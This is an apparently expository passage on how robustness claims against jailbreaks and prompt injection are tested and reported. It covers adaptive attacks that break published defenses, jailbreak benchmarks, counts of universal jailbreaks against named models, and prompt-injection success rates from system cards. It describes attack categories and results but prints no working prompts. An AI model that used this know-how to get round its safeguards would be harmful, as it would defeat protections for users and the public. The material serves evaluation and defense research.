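Once the company withdraws a model snapshot, even a precise identifier no longer lets others repeat the test. The only evidence left is what the authors saved, so they should keep every prompt and response, together with the judge's decision, to let others at least check the scoring.

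### Attack prompts that authors may withhold

A prompt that gets language models to explain how to build a weapon may be harmful to publish, unlike an altered picture of a panda. Benchmark designers disagree about what to do with such prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes JailbreakBench, whose designers collect and archive successful jailbreaks so that others can reproduce results and compare new defenses with old ones.

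MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, withheld the prompts in its jailbreak benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons. Publishing the prompts could make misuse easier, particularly against open-weight models, which no company can fix once people have downloaded them. It would also let developers raise their scores without making their models safer, by training them on the test prompts or tuning them to satisfy the judge. The team treated each decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm it could do.

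They settled on two levels of access.

| Anyone can see | Only authorized reviewers can see |
|---|---|
| The categories of attack | The specific attacks, the finished prompts and the code |
| The scoring rules and the automated judge's error rates | The models inside the judge, their instructions and their thresholds |
| Each system's overall grade, and results by type of harm for all systems combined | Each system's prompts, responses and scores |

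They held back each system's results by type of harm partly because the judge's error rate was still above their target, and they didn't want to publish such sensitive figures without a margin of error.

The argument about training on the test is the stronger of the two. The benchmark uses attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker can find many of them elsewhere. Withholding the prompts still hides which attacks the team chose and how it adapted them. The prompts are easier to keep secret with the eight systems in this release than with a closed model, because all eight have open weights and an evaluator can run them privately. A company that hosts its own model receives every test prompt.

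The main drawback is that the public can't look for mistakes like the one in SABRE. If a faulty line of code weakened one of the attacks, every system would seem safer than it is, and only an authorized reviewer could find out why. So far, one of MLCommons's member organizations has reviewed the attack code, but a review from outside the consortium would be more convincing.

Researchers who publish defenses seldom need to withhold as much. They can usually release the defense, its trained model and the scoring code, and withhold only the prompts and answers that could do harm. Maple and colleagues suggest depositing such material in a secure archive or a confidential appendix, with a timestamp. A reviewer who later gets access can then check that the researchers haven't changed it since publishing their results.

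## How far authors and conferences have adopted the rules

Carlini and colleagues had no way to enforce their checklist. Several teams have since reviewed published papers to see what authors state, test and release. None of them scored papers against the whole checklist, so each review covers only part of it, and most of the reviews examined different groups of papers. Carlini and colleagues also warned that full compliance would not prove that a defense works.

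### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

By 2020, researchers who proposed defenses at the main machine-learning conferences were following much of the advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses recently accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. All thirteen claimed white-box robustness within an ℓp limit, so Tramèr and colleagues could test each claim under its own threat model. Every team had published its source code or supplied it on request, whereas two years earlier only four of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues studied had complete code available. Almost all of the thirteen papers also included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested this way at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

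The attacks cut the accuracy of all thirteen defenses well below the published figures, and most fell to the level of an undefended model. The attacks used only techniques that other researchers had already published, so the defenders could have run them too. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen papers to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen defenses is weaker evidence about defenses in general than thirteen failures in a random sample would be. When they expected two defenses to fail in the same situations, they kept only one. They reported on every defense they initially selected, so they did not omit any that survived. They also say that some version of these ideas may yet improve robustness, if a strong adaptive evaluation supports it.

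Many of the original evaluations were called adaptive but weren't. Authors often ran an attack that had broken an earlier defense without working out how to change it for their own defense. The approximate gradient that broke image quilting was an adaptive attack because Athalye and colleagues designed it for quilting. If it is run unchanged on a different kind of defense, it is a standard attack, even if the paper calls it adaptive.

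Five of the thirteen cases illustrate a mistake that is harder to see, in the score that an attack program tries to raise. Suppose a defense combines a classifier with a detector, and the attacker's program looks for the image x′ with the highest value of

S(x′) = w(x′) + h(x′)

where w is positive if the classifier gives a wrong answer and h is positive if the detector lets the image pass. An image with w = 1 and h = 2 fools both parts and scores 3. But an image with w = −1 and h = 5 scores 4, although the classifier still gets it right. A perfect search would therefore return the failed attack and discard the successful one. Authors could report this attack with its step size and its 1,000 steps, exactly as the checklist asks, and readers might never notice that more steps can't help.

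Three of the defenses, like thermometer encoding before them, combine a new idea with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations are less robust than adversarial training alone.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that each one needs careful tuning to its target. AI agents have since broken some published defenses unaided, which suggests the first claim was too strong. The second still holds, since those agents also had to work out what was particular about each defense.

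### Language-model defenses, tested mostly on old attacks

The habit of adaptive testing did not carry over to language models. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve well-known defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, ranging from extra instructions in the prompt to retraining the model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

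Two of the twelve defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. LLMail-Inject also tested Spotlighting. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted material. Attack success was as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed set of prompt injections, but an automated search that adjusted its attacks to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. RPO, which adds an optimized prompt to block jailbreaks, failed against 96% of attacks by one method and 98% by another.

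Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Participants found successful attacks in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. The participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

The team checked the successes by hand, so errors by an automated judge can't explain the results. But readers can't use the percentages to rank the defenses, because the team tested each defense on its designers' own benchmarks, with whichever attack seemed most likely to beat it. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and many attempts. A defense might do better in a service that strictly limits attempts, but the operator would have to test that separately.

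In most of the papers that Nasr and colleagues criticize, the authors tested their defense on a fixed list of prompts that had worked against an earlier model. Others ran a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it, often with little computation. Nasr and colleagues judge adaptive evaluation for language models to be "strictly *worse*" than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

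They support this judgment with examples, not a count. It makes more sense as a statement about how much an unadapted test reveals than as a claim that fewer authors run adaptive attacks. Standard attacks are much less reliable against language models than against image classifiers, so a defense that stops only those attacks has passed a much easier test. A decline in adaptive attacks would be hard to reconcile with the figure of close to zero for 2017, which comes from a paper that two of the same people, Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini, helped write.

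### Threat models at security conferences

Much of the other evidence comes from four leading computer security conferences: the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the previous ten years of these conferences for ten common pitfalls. Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently, then discussed it in front of a third, who could settle disputes. Before these discussions, their ratings had an agreement score of 0.832, where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.8 counts as reliable. When in doubt, the reviewers decided in the authors' favor.

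Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers that apply machine learning to security problems such as detecting malware or network intrusions. They found an "inappropriate threat model" at least partly present in more than half of them. They use this label for papers that ignore attacks on the learning component itself, such as evasion or tampering with the training data, so the figure doesn't directly measure how many authors fail to state a threat model.

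A paper could therefore describe malware authors in detail and still get this label, if it does so without considering that they might rewrite their programs to fool the detector. Testing an evasion attack could be enough to avoid the label, even if readers can't reconstruct the attack's limits. The finding is indirect evidence that many security researchers didn't think of their own models as targets, but it is little evidence of how precisely people write threat models when they do. Arp and colleagues also reviewed only 30 papers, which they chose to represent a variety of topics. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for a share near one half.

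Apruzzese and colleagues went through all 1,549 papers that the same four conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defenses against them. Only 24 of the 88 considered defenses. Public source code was available for 51% of the 88, and only three gave the cost of an attack or defense in money.

They compared the definitions that authors gave, but did not count how many of these papers state a threat model. They found the confusion over "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" described earlier. For example, one paper's white-box attacker is almost the same as another's gray-box attacker, since both know the model but not its training data.

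The word "access" has also been used unclearly. One paper says in a single sentence that the attacker has no access to the model and has access to it through a programming interface, presumably meaning that the attacker can query the model but not inspect its internals. Many papers on query attacks say only that the model returns "a probability", without specifying whether the attacker sees the score for one class or for all of them.

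All of these authors could truthfully say they had provided a threat model, but a critic might still be unable to tell whether a new attack falls within it. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the "box" terms and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each named component, and whether "access" means reading it or changing it. This would prevent most of the confusions above, although "limited", like "gray-box", still needs a list of what the attacker knows.

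### How many papers come with code, and how much of it runs

More people have counted papers that release code than papers that state a threat model, probably because a link is easier to check. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), the largest study of machine-learning papers in security, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues examined 744 papers published at the same four conferences between 2013 and 2022. They looked for code in the papers, on the authors' websites and through search engines, then tried to run what they found. The work took an estimated eight person-years.

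| Stage reached | Papers | Share of all 744 |
|---|---|---|
| Code available | 298 | 40% |
| Code runs | about 130 | 18% |
| Code gives the results in the paper | 59 | 8% |

44% of the available programs ran, although another passage in the paper gives 42%. Some that ran produced nothing to compare with the paper. One program that was supposed to demonstrate a performance gain printed only "DONE!".

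The figures in the last two rows are probably too low. Olszewski and colleagues spent at most an hour fixing each program and trained models for ten hours, though some models needed months. But they were generous in judging the results, accepting any figure within 5% of the published one.

Only 17% of the artifacts (the code, data and models that authors release with a paper) included a trained model, so about 50 of the 744 papers (7%) provided one. This is a serious gap for robustness claims, because critics need the original model. Written descriptions didn't always make up for missing code. Olszewski and colleagues found that 312 papers described the model's settings fully, 165 partially and 267 not at all.

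These figures cover every paper that trained a model, including many unrelated to attacks on machine learning. Authors who study such attacks appear to release code somewhat more often, since Apruzzese and colleagues found a rate of 51%, but their sample also leaves out the earlier years, when sharing code may have been less common.

To improve reproducibility, conferences have set up artifact evaluation committees, whose volunteers check what authors submit and award badges for artifacts that are available, that run, or that reproduce the paper's results. USENIX Security introduced its committee in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues tested whether the share of papers with code was higher from 2020 on than before. They shuffled the data between the two periods 10,000 times, and 6.8% of the shuffles produced a larger difference than the real one (p = 0.068), so they concluded that the change was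 not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence against committees than it may sound. With a p-value of 0.068, the data don't rule out chance, but they don't show that nothing changed. More importantly, only USENIX Security, which published 232 of the 744 papers, had a committee during the study period, so the other three conferences would have diluted any effect. Even a significant rise wouldn't have proved much, since authors may have been sharing more code everywhere for other reasons.

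Olszewski and colleagues also noticed that artifacts worked more often if their authors had submitted them to the committee, but there were too few artifacts for a statistical test. The committee may have helped authors fix problems. People are also likely to volunteer for inspection when they already know their code works.

Newer counts are higher. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani, 2026) started from records of 2,268 papers that the four conferences published from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 1,916 (84%) had a usable link to an artifact, and 1,892 of the links worked. Only 1,388 artifacts, from 61% of the papers, contained source code. The other artifacts were datasets, documents, websites and similar material.

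The two studies cover different research, so the difference between 40% and 61% can't be read as a rise. Rani's figures include all areas of computer security, and the records may not cover every paper that the conferences published. Rani scanned the programs for security weaknesses but did not check whether they reproduce the papers' results. The newer counts show that links are now common, but not whether more than 8% of papers would pass the test that Olszewski and colleagues applied.

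Checking all this code takes more time than volunteers have. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) had a language model install and run artifacts from the Olszewski study. It succeeded without help on 28% of the artifacts that people had been able to run. Stronger models could presumably do more. A second tool estimates how reproducible a work is from the paper's text. A third checks for the ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues described, and it detected seven of them with high accuracy, but was tested on only 30 papers.

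The two tools that read text need more caution than the one that runs code, since a paper's wording doesn't affect whether its program runs. The text-reading tools could reward authors who have learned to write the right sentences about reproducibility and threat models, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that such sentences can mean little.

### What conferences require

USENIX Security's rules have become much stricter since its artifact evaluation committee (AEC) began. Its *Call for AEC Members* describes a compulsory check as new in 2025.

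| Conference year | Rule on artifacts |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Authors may submit artifacts for evaluation |
| 2025 | Authors of accepted papers must submit artifacts, and the committee checks that they are available |
| 2026 | The conference rejects accepted papers if the authors withhold artifacts without a satisfactory reason |
| 2027 | Authors must give reviewers access within three days of the paper deadline, or explain why they can't |

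For 2026, USENIX mentioned licenses, confidentiality agreements and ethical concerns as legitimate reasons for withholding artifacts, but still expected authors to release whatever they could, such as the code when the data are proprietary. The 2026 *Submission instructions* on secartifacts, a website about artifact evaluation at security conferences, let reviewers decide whether a reason is good enough. The instructions also call for a permanent archive and do not accept a link to GitHub or a personal website, where authors can change or delete files. A fixed copy would have prevented some of the confusion over the three versions of SABRE.

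For the 2027 conference, USENIX accepts a paper only if its authors publicly release everything they can, and the committee checks that the artifacts are available. Authors may request a separate check of whether the artifacts run and reproduce the results. Reviewers can open the code while judging the paper but do not have to run it, so a program that crashes could still meet every compulsory requirement.

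In its advice for the same conference, USENIX now says that all papers on the security of machine learning should provide a threat model that sets out the attackers the authors have in mind, the parts of the system open to attack, how general the attack is, and how practical it is. A paper on robustness is in scope only if it involves an adversary who deliberately interferes with the system, and the organizers may reject out-of-scope papers without review. Researchers who use attacks only to look for rare failures, or to compare models with people, would have to publish elsewhere.

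This list overlaps only partly with the goals, knowledge and capabilities in the 2019 guidelines. It seems to be written for attack papers, since two of its four items are about the attack. A defense paper could cover all four without giving an ε, a norm or a number of queries, and a critic could not then test its claim. The rule does ensure that reviewers have a description of the attacker to question.

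Other security conferences rely more on encouragement. IEEE S&P "strongly encouraged" authors with papers accepted for 2027 to share their artifacts, and a committee evaluates those they submit. The 2026 paper template for ACM CCS includes an appendix headed "Open Science", which makes it obvious when authors have nothing to put there.

Machine-learning conferences, where many defenses first appear, have relied largely on checklists that authors fill in themselves. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, describe the checklist NeurIPS introduced in 2021, on which authors are asked to confirm that they have disclosed information such as training details, error bars and computing resources. ICML adopted similar guidelines. Keita and Homan object that authors who made up their results could tick every box. They also point out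 that artifact evaluation is optional at most conferences and usually happens after acceptance, too late to affect the decision. Even a successful evaluation shows only that the code can produce results, not that it produced the ones in the paper.

A simpler problem for robustness papers is that an author can answer questions about training details, error bars and computing resources honestly and completely without saying who the attacker is.

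Keita and Homan want conferences to require a signed record that ties each published number to an actual run of the code, made by software the author doesn't control. They built such a system, K-Veritas, so they have an interest in the proposal. It would make invented numbers much harder to publish. But the misleading figures for the thirteen defenses above came from real attacks that were too weak, not from fraud, so a signed record would have certified those figures as authentic.

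### Keeping track after publication

A conference decides whether to accept a paper once, but someone may break its defense at any time afterwards. Community registers are meant to record such failures, but of the two described earlier, RobustML received too few evaluations from volunteers, and RobustBench excludes many unusual defenses, the ones that most need individual attention. Conferences could help by asking authors who break a defense to register the result, much as they now ask authors to archive code. This would take a few minutes, and these authors already have the information.

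### Do reviewers ask too much of defenses?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the new norms have made reviewers too suspicious. They say so many defenses have failed that reviewers now assume the next one will too, and reject it over attacks they don't specify. In their view, authors can't answer such an objection during a short review period, so they have little reason to work on defenses.

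Eykholt and colleagues give two examples from ICLR 2020. A reviewer of one rejected paper called the defense "merely a clever version of gradient masking", another name for hiding the gradient, and said that it was just harder to design attacks against it. In the other case, a reviewer told the authors to follow the community's guidelines and carry out an adaptive evaluation. The authors, who had already done one, asked how to make it stronger and got no answer. Eykholt and colleagues have no connection with either paper and take no position on whether the defenses worked, so the reviews were unhelpful but the decisions may have been right.

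They also counted 21 papers that presented evasion attacks and four that presented defenses against them at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security in 2023, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio was less than three to one among the 88 papers from 2019 to 2021, although that sample covered more conferences and more kinds of attack.

Reviewers may not have caused the imbalance. If the two conferences received 105 attack papers and 20 defense papers, they accepted 20% of each. Attacks are also easier to produce, since one success is enough. To show that reviewers treat defenses more harshly, Eykholt and colleagues would need to know how many papers of each kind the conferences received and, ideally, how good they were.

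Their complaint that reviewers are too easy on attacks has better support. They examine a USENIX Security 2023 paper in which a hospital staff member hides improper access to patient records from a detection model. The attack assumes that the staff member has white-box access to the model, which the hospital's IT department would normally control. An attacker who knows all of the access logs can hide the target access 77% of the time and can hide all of the extra accesses made as cover. If the attacker knows only 30% of the logs, these rates fall to 70% and 25%.

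But 30% of a week's log is about 24,700 accesses. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140 accesses. The estimate leaves out what the doctor learns from colleagues, but that could hardly close the gap. The 2027 rule that authors must discuss how practical an attack is would at least require them to address this gap.

Eykholt and colleagues think defenders should be allowed to use ordinary security measures, such as watching for suspicious queries, instead of having to make the model itself nearly perfect. To illustrate this, they put a detector in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The detector stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm if a new one is nearly identical to an earlier one, as happens when an attack improves an image step by step. It caught a gradient attack in 93 of 100 trials and,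 in a separate test, raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice recordings.

They then had the attacker send unrelated, harmless images between the steps of the attack, to push the earlier attack images out of the detector's memory. With 35 rounds of harmless images between steps, the detector still caught 75 of 100 attacks, but with more than 35 the attacker almost always succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the extra queries take time and cost money, and that the detector will catch an attacker who guesses the number of rounds wrongly. This is reasonable for an attacker who must send every query to the defended system. However, the gradient attack in this test needs the model's weights, and someone who has the weights can prepare the image on their own computer and submit it once.

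The experiment shows why reviewers ask about adaptive attacks. A result of 93 out of 100 looked excellent until someone made a small effort to evade the detector. Eykholt and colleagues deserve credit for publishing both the original result and the result after evasion, because the first alone would have badly misled readers.

They mention the usual justification for the reviewers' attitude, that a defense has to hold against all permitted attacks while an attack has to work only once, but reject it on the grounds that researchers have paid too little attention to realistic limits on the attacker. But a realistic limit only makes the set of permitted attacks smaller, and the defense still has to withstand every attack in that set, including those the reviewer hasn't thought of. Reviewers also have some reason to be suspicious, because the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke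 had all satisfied reviewers, and almost all came with adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues were not responding to this complaint, but their results suggest that reviewers of language-model defenses have more often been too trusting than too strict.

A reviewer who thinks that a defense merely hides its gradient can say so without a working attack, by asking whether accuracy falls to zero as ε grows and whether an attack that only queries the model ever succeeds on an image where the gradient attack failed. Both results are on the 2019 checklist, and authors who include them from the start won't have to produce them in a week if a reviewer asks. Eykholt and colleagues themselves call for shared guidelines on threat models and acceptable evaluations. If a defense passes such tests and the reviewer still can't say what result would change their mind, the objection has the same fault as a robustness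 claim without a threat model, because no experiment could refute it.

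## Threat models in public benchmarks and AI developers' reports

Companies that release language models usually publish a system card, a report on the new model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. Many system cards include claims about jailbreaks and prompt injection. A company can publish a system card without the peer review that a conference paper must pass. It decides who may test the model and with which protections switched on, and it can change the system at any time after the test.

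It is often unclear which system a claim covers. OpenAI describes three layers of protection: training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen the system as a whole, and later detection of misuse. An attack that gets past the refusal training may still fail against a classifier. Protections also differ between customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI is more conservative with accounts it considers higher risk. Two testers could therefore get different results from what they both call the same model, so a claim needs to specify the release, the active protections and the type of account.

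The company may also be the judge of whether an attack worked. In 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders can't check its usage records, and they can judge the point about public information only if the company has said beforehand how much detail makes an answer a failure.

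### STREAM and tests of dangerous capabilities

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how developers report tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. It doesn't cover tests of the model's defenses. But a developer who concludes that a model lacks a dangerous capability is claiming that no way of asking will get dangerous help from it, which is much like a robustness claim. If the testers don't try hard enough to draw the capability out, the model looks safer than it is, just as a weak attack makes a defense look stronger than it is.

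STREAM has 28 criteria. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum level and a full point for meeting the higher one. Four of the criteria correspond closely to parts of a robustness claim.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The type of actor, the route of misuse and the AI capability that would enable it | Which threat model each test informs, why the test suits it, and any major limitations |
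| Meaning of a score | Whether the score is strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Which scores would show this, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Safeguards | Which ones were active, and whether testers tried to bypass them | How hard the testers tried, for example in hours, or why they didn't try |
| Conclusion | What evidence would have changed it | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

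McCaslin and colleagues illustrate each criterion with sample text. Their sample threat model describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, for whom laboratory technique is a major barrier. This description is much more useful than "malicious actors" because readers can consider whether a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant to such a group.

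The criterion on safeguards prevents a common confusion between refusal and inability. A model that refuses every question on a pathogen test scores zero, even if it could answer them all correctly without its safeguards. Unless the report mentions the refusals, readers may conclude that the model lacks the information, when an attacker could extract it with a jailbreak.

STREAM grades only how developers report their tests. A developer could earn full marks for badly designed tests if the report gave readers enough information to notice the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

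*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, but the reporting on individual tests was much worse. The reporting on each model's best-reported test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. None of the companies specified what results would have refuted its conclusions.

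The three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have known its requirements. All three graders had helped write STREAM, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The graders chose some of the most detailed reports available at the time, so a wider sample would probably have done worse.

In one of their examples, a missing detail in OpenAI's report could have led readers to conclude that o3 was no more capable than the older o1. In the report, both models scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. The test's designers recommend a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

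### The MLCommons benchmark's attacker

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 tests defenses. Maple and colleagues specify an attacker who sends one text prompt and sees the reply, but has no access to the model's weights or system prompt. They exclude multi-turn conversations, images, agents that use tools, and any tampering with the model.

The attacker's goal is a reply that violates a written safety standard. A judge made up of language models gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behavior as acceptable and one for helping someone carry it out. A 2 on either scale is normally a violation. Common knowledge scores only 1 for help, so Anthropic's argument about public information would have some merit under this standard too. Unlike Anthropic, MLCommons published its rule along with the results.

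Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as plain requests and then rewritten using known jailbreak methods. They report the difference as the resilience gap:

resilience gap = (share of safe replies without attack) − (share of safe replies under attack)

On average, the attacks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Under attack, the models gave unsafe replies to nearly the same share of requests about violent crime (16.67%) and about suicide and self-harm (16.05%). Without an attack, the rates were 1.56% for violent crime and 14.06% for suicide and self-harm, so the attacks caused most of the failures on violent crime but few of those on suicide and self-harm.

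Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies to requests rewritten as jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have failed to understand the rewritten requests or recognized them as jailbreaks, or that the judge may have misread the replies. Attackers can still send the plain request, so a negative gap doesn't mean that knowing jailbreaks makes them worse off.

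Negative gaps are possible because the benchmark averages over attacks, most of which may be useless against a particular model. Role-play and template attacks got unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while several other categories did so 12% to 15% of the time. The 2019 guidelines recommend counting a request as broken if any attack on it succeeds, which would reflect a real attacker's success better than the 18.65% average does.

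The attacks were also not adaptive. Maple and colleagues chose each attack's settings by trying it on three models, only one of which was among the eight they later tested. They disclose that this overlap may have exaggerated that model's gap.

On replies that humans had labeled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's replies even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark, perhaps because many of the replies there were plain refusals. Publishing the error rates was good practice, but readers can't use them to correct the results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe-reply rates as precise.

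### The AI Security Leaderboard's Minimal Standard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, tested commercial models through their developers' own interfaces, with whatever protections the developers had in place. It also proposed a Minimal Standard, which a model meets if known and easily found jailbreaks can't reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The paper states that a model that passes may still be insecure, but that one that fails lacks protections other companies already use.

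They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They tried the combinations on a few harmful requests, kept those that worked on at least half, and repeated this with more requests. They then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in a given area, such as biology or cyberattacks, and counted a combination as a "universal" jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

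| Model (July 2026 results) | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise raised the success rate from about 6% of combinations to 77% against Grok 4.5, and from about 2% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost estimates assume an attacker who has the team's software but picks combinations at random, so they could be far too high for an attacker with the tester's experience. An attacker without the software might have to pay more.

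The zeros are good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist these techniques much better than the other two models, but they don't rule out a working combination. When 1,000 random draws produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If the sample is representative, there could be up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues handle this well by publishing a lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak for these models.

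The 75% rule is also stricter than it looks because the automated judges missed 23.6% of the replies that humans considered successful jailbreaks. If they missed the same share for every combination, one that worked on every request would score only about 76% and barely qualify. The misses can't be that evenly spread, since hundreds of combinations passed, but the counts are probably too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. The rule also sets a demanding goal for the attacker, since someone who wants help with one task doesn't need a jailbreak that works on 54 of 72 requests.

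### The three standards and the 2019 checklist

None of the three standards covers everything that Carlini and colleagues asked for in 2019, partly because their authors had different purposes.

| Item | STREAM | MLCommons benchmark | AI Security Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Actor, route of misuse and enabling capability | A reply that violates a written standard in one of 11 areas of harm | Usable answers to 75% of the requests in one area |
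| Knowledge | The actor's skills, but not what the actor knows about the safeguards | No weights or system prompt | Published jailbreak techniques and access through the developer's interface |
| Permitted inputs | How testers prompted the model and which tools it had | One text prompt, using known methods | Combinations of 67 techniques, with fixed follow-up messages |
| Budget | Number of runs, limits on time and text, effort spent on bypassing safeguards | No adaptation to the model's replies | 1,500 combinations, no adaptation, estimated cost in dollars |
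| Ordinary performance | No item on harmless requests | Harmful requests without an attack | Harmful requests without an attack |
| Reproducibility | Model version, a sample question and prompts where possible | Named models and published scoring rules, but secret attacks | Named models, settings and test dates, with the successful jailbreaks redacted |

The biggest gap is in measuring performance on ordinary requests. The MLCommons benchmark and the leaderboard both compare harmful requests with and without an attack, so a model that refused everything would get perfect results on both. Maple and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend reading their scores together with a measure of the model's capability.

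A fixed set of attacks makes a claim easy to test. If a company says that its model meets the Minimal Standard, anyone can refute the claim by finding a combination of the listed techniques that reliably works. But the claim could be true of a model that fails as soon as an attacker reads its replies and adjusts. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt in this way from version 1.0 because running them at this scale would be too expensive, though they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models.

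The Minimal Standard would be a poor threat model under the 2019 guidelines, under which a threat model may not restrict the attacker's method. It works better as a screening test, which is how Timm and colleagues present it. The risk is that companies will cite a pass as proof of security.

Because MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, a critic who breaks one of the eight models can't tell whether the attack was on the list, and so can't show that the published score is wrong. The leaderboard's approach has some of the advantages of both secrecy and openness. Timm and colleagues describe the types of technique publicly, but there are so many combinations that it is hard to prepare for each one.

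### What official bodies ask developers to state

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for developers. They should state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

For the first step, the institute suggests turning the usage policy into a requirement on the safeguards. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" is a rule for users, so no test of the model could show it to be false. A successful attack would, however, refute the claim that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks. The institute also considers it valuable to specify which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. That advice could be stronger, since the requirement is hard to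 test without those details.

The institute distinguishes safeguards that keep attackers from getting harmful output, safeguards that deny them access, and measures that maintain both over time. These categories suit a deployed product better than the 2019 checklist, which was written for models that stay the same after publication. For example, a company that relies on banning accounts can report that as an access safeguard. Regular reassessment matters because new jailbreaks keep appearing and the company keeps changing the system.

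For the last step, the AI Security Institute wants developers to write a justification and share it with outside reviewers. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that connects each piece of evidence to a conclusion about safety.

Other official guidance is more general. NIST, the US standards agency, points out in a draft on misuse that the risk depends on the model, on the attackers' motivations, resources and constraints, and on how companies build the model into their applications. Evaluators therefore can't apply a chatbot's threat model unchanged to an agent that reads email. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the uses it is meant to inform, and to document their metrics, datasets and procedures. An evaluator could follow that advice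 and still leave out the attacker, so evaluators also need something like the British principles.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection in system cards

Some system cards now contain the details that these standards call for. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt injection success rates by type of task, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

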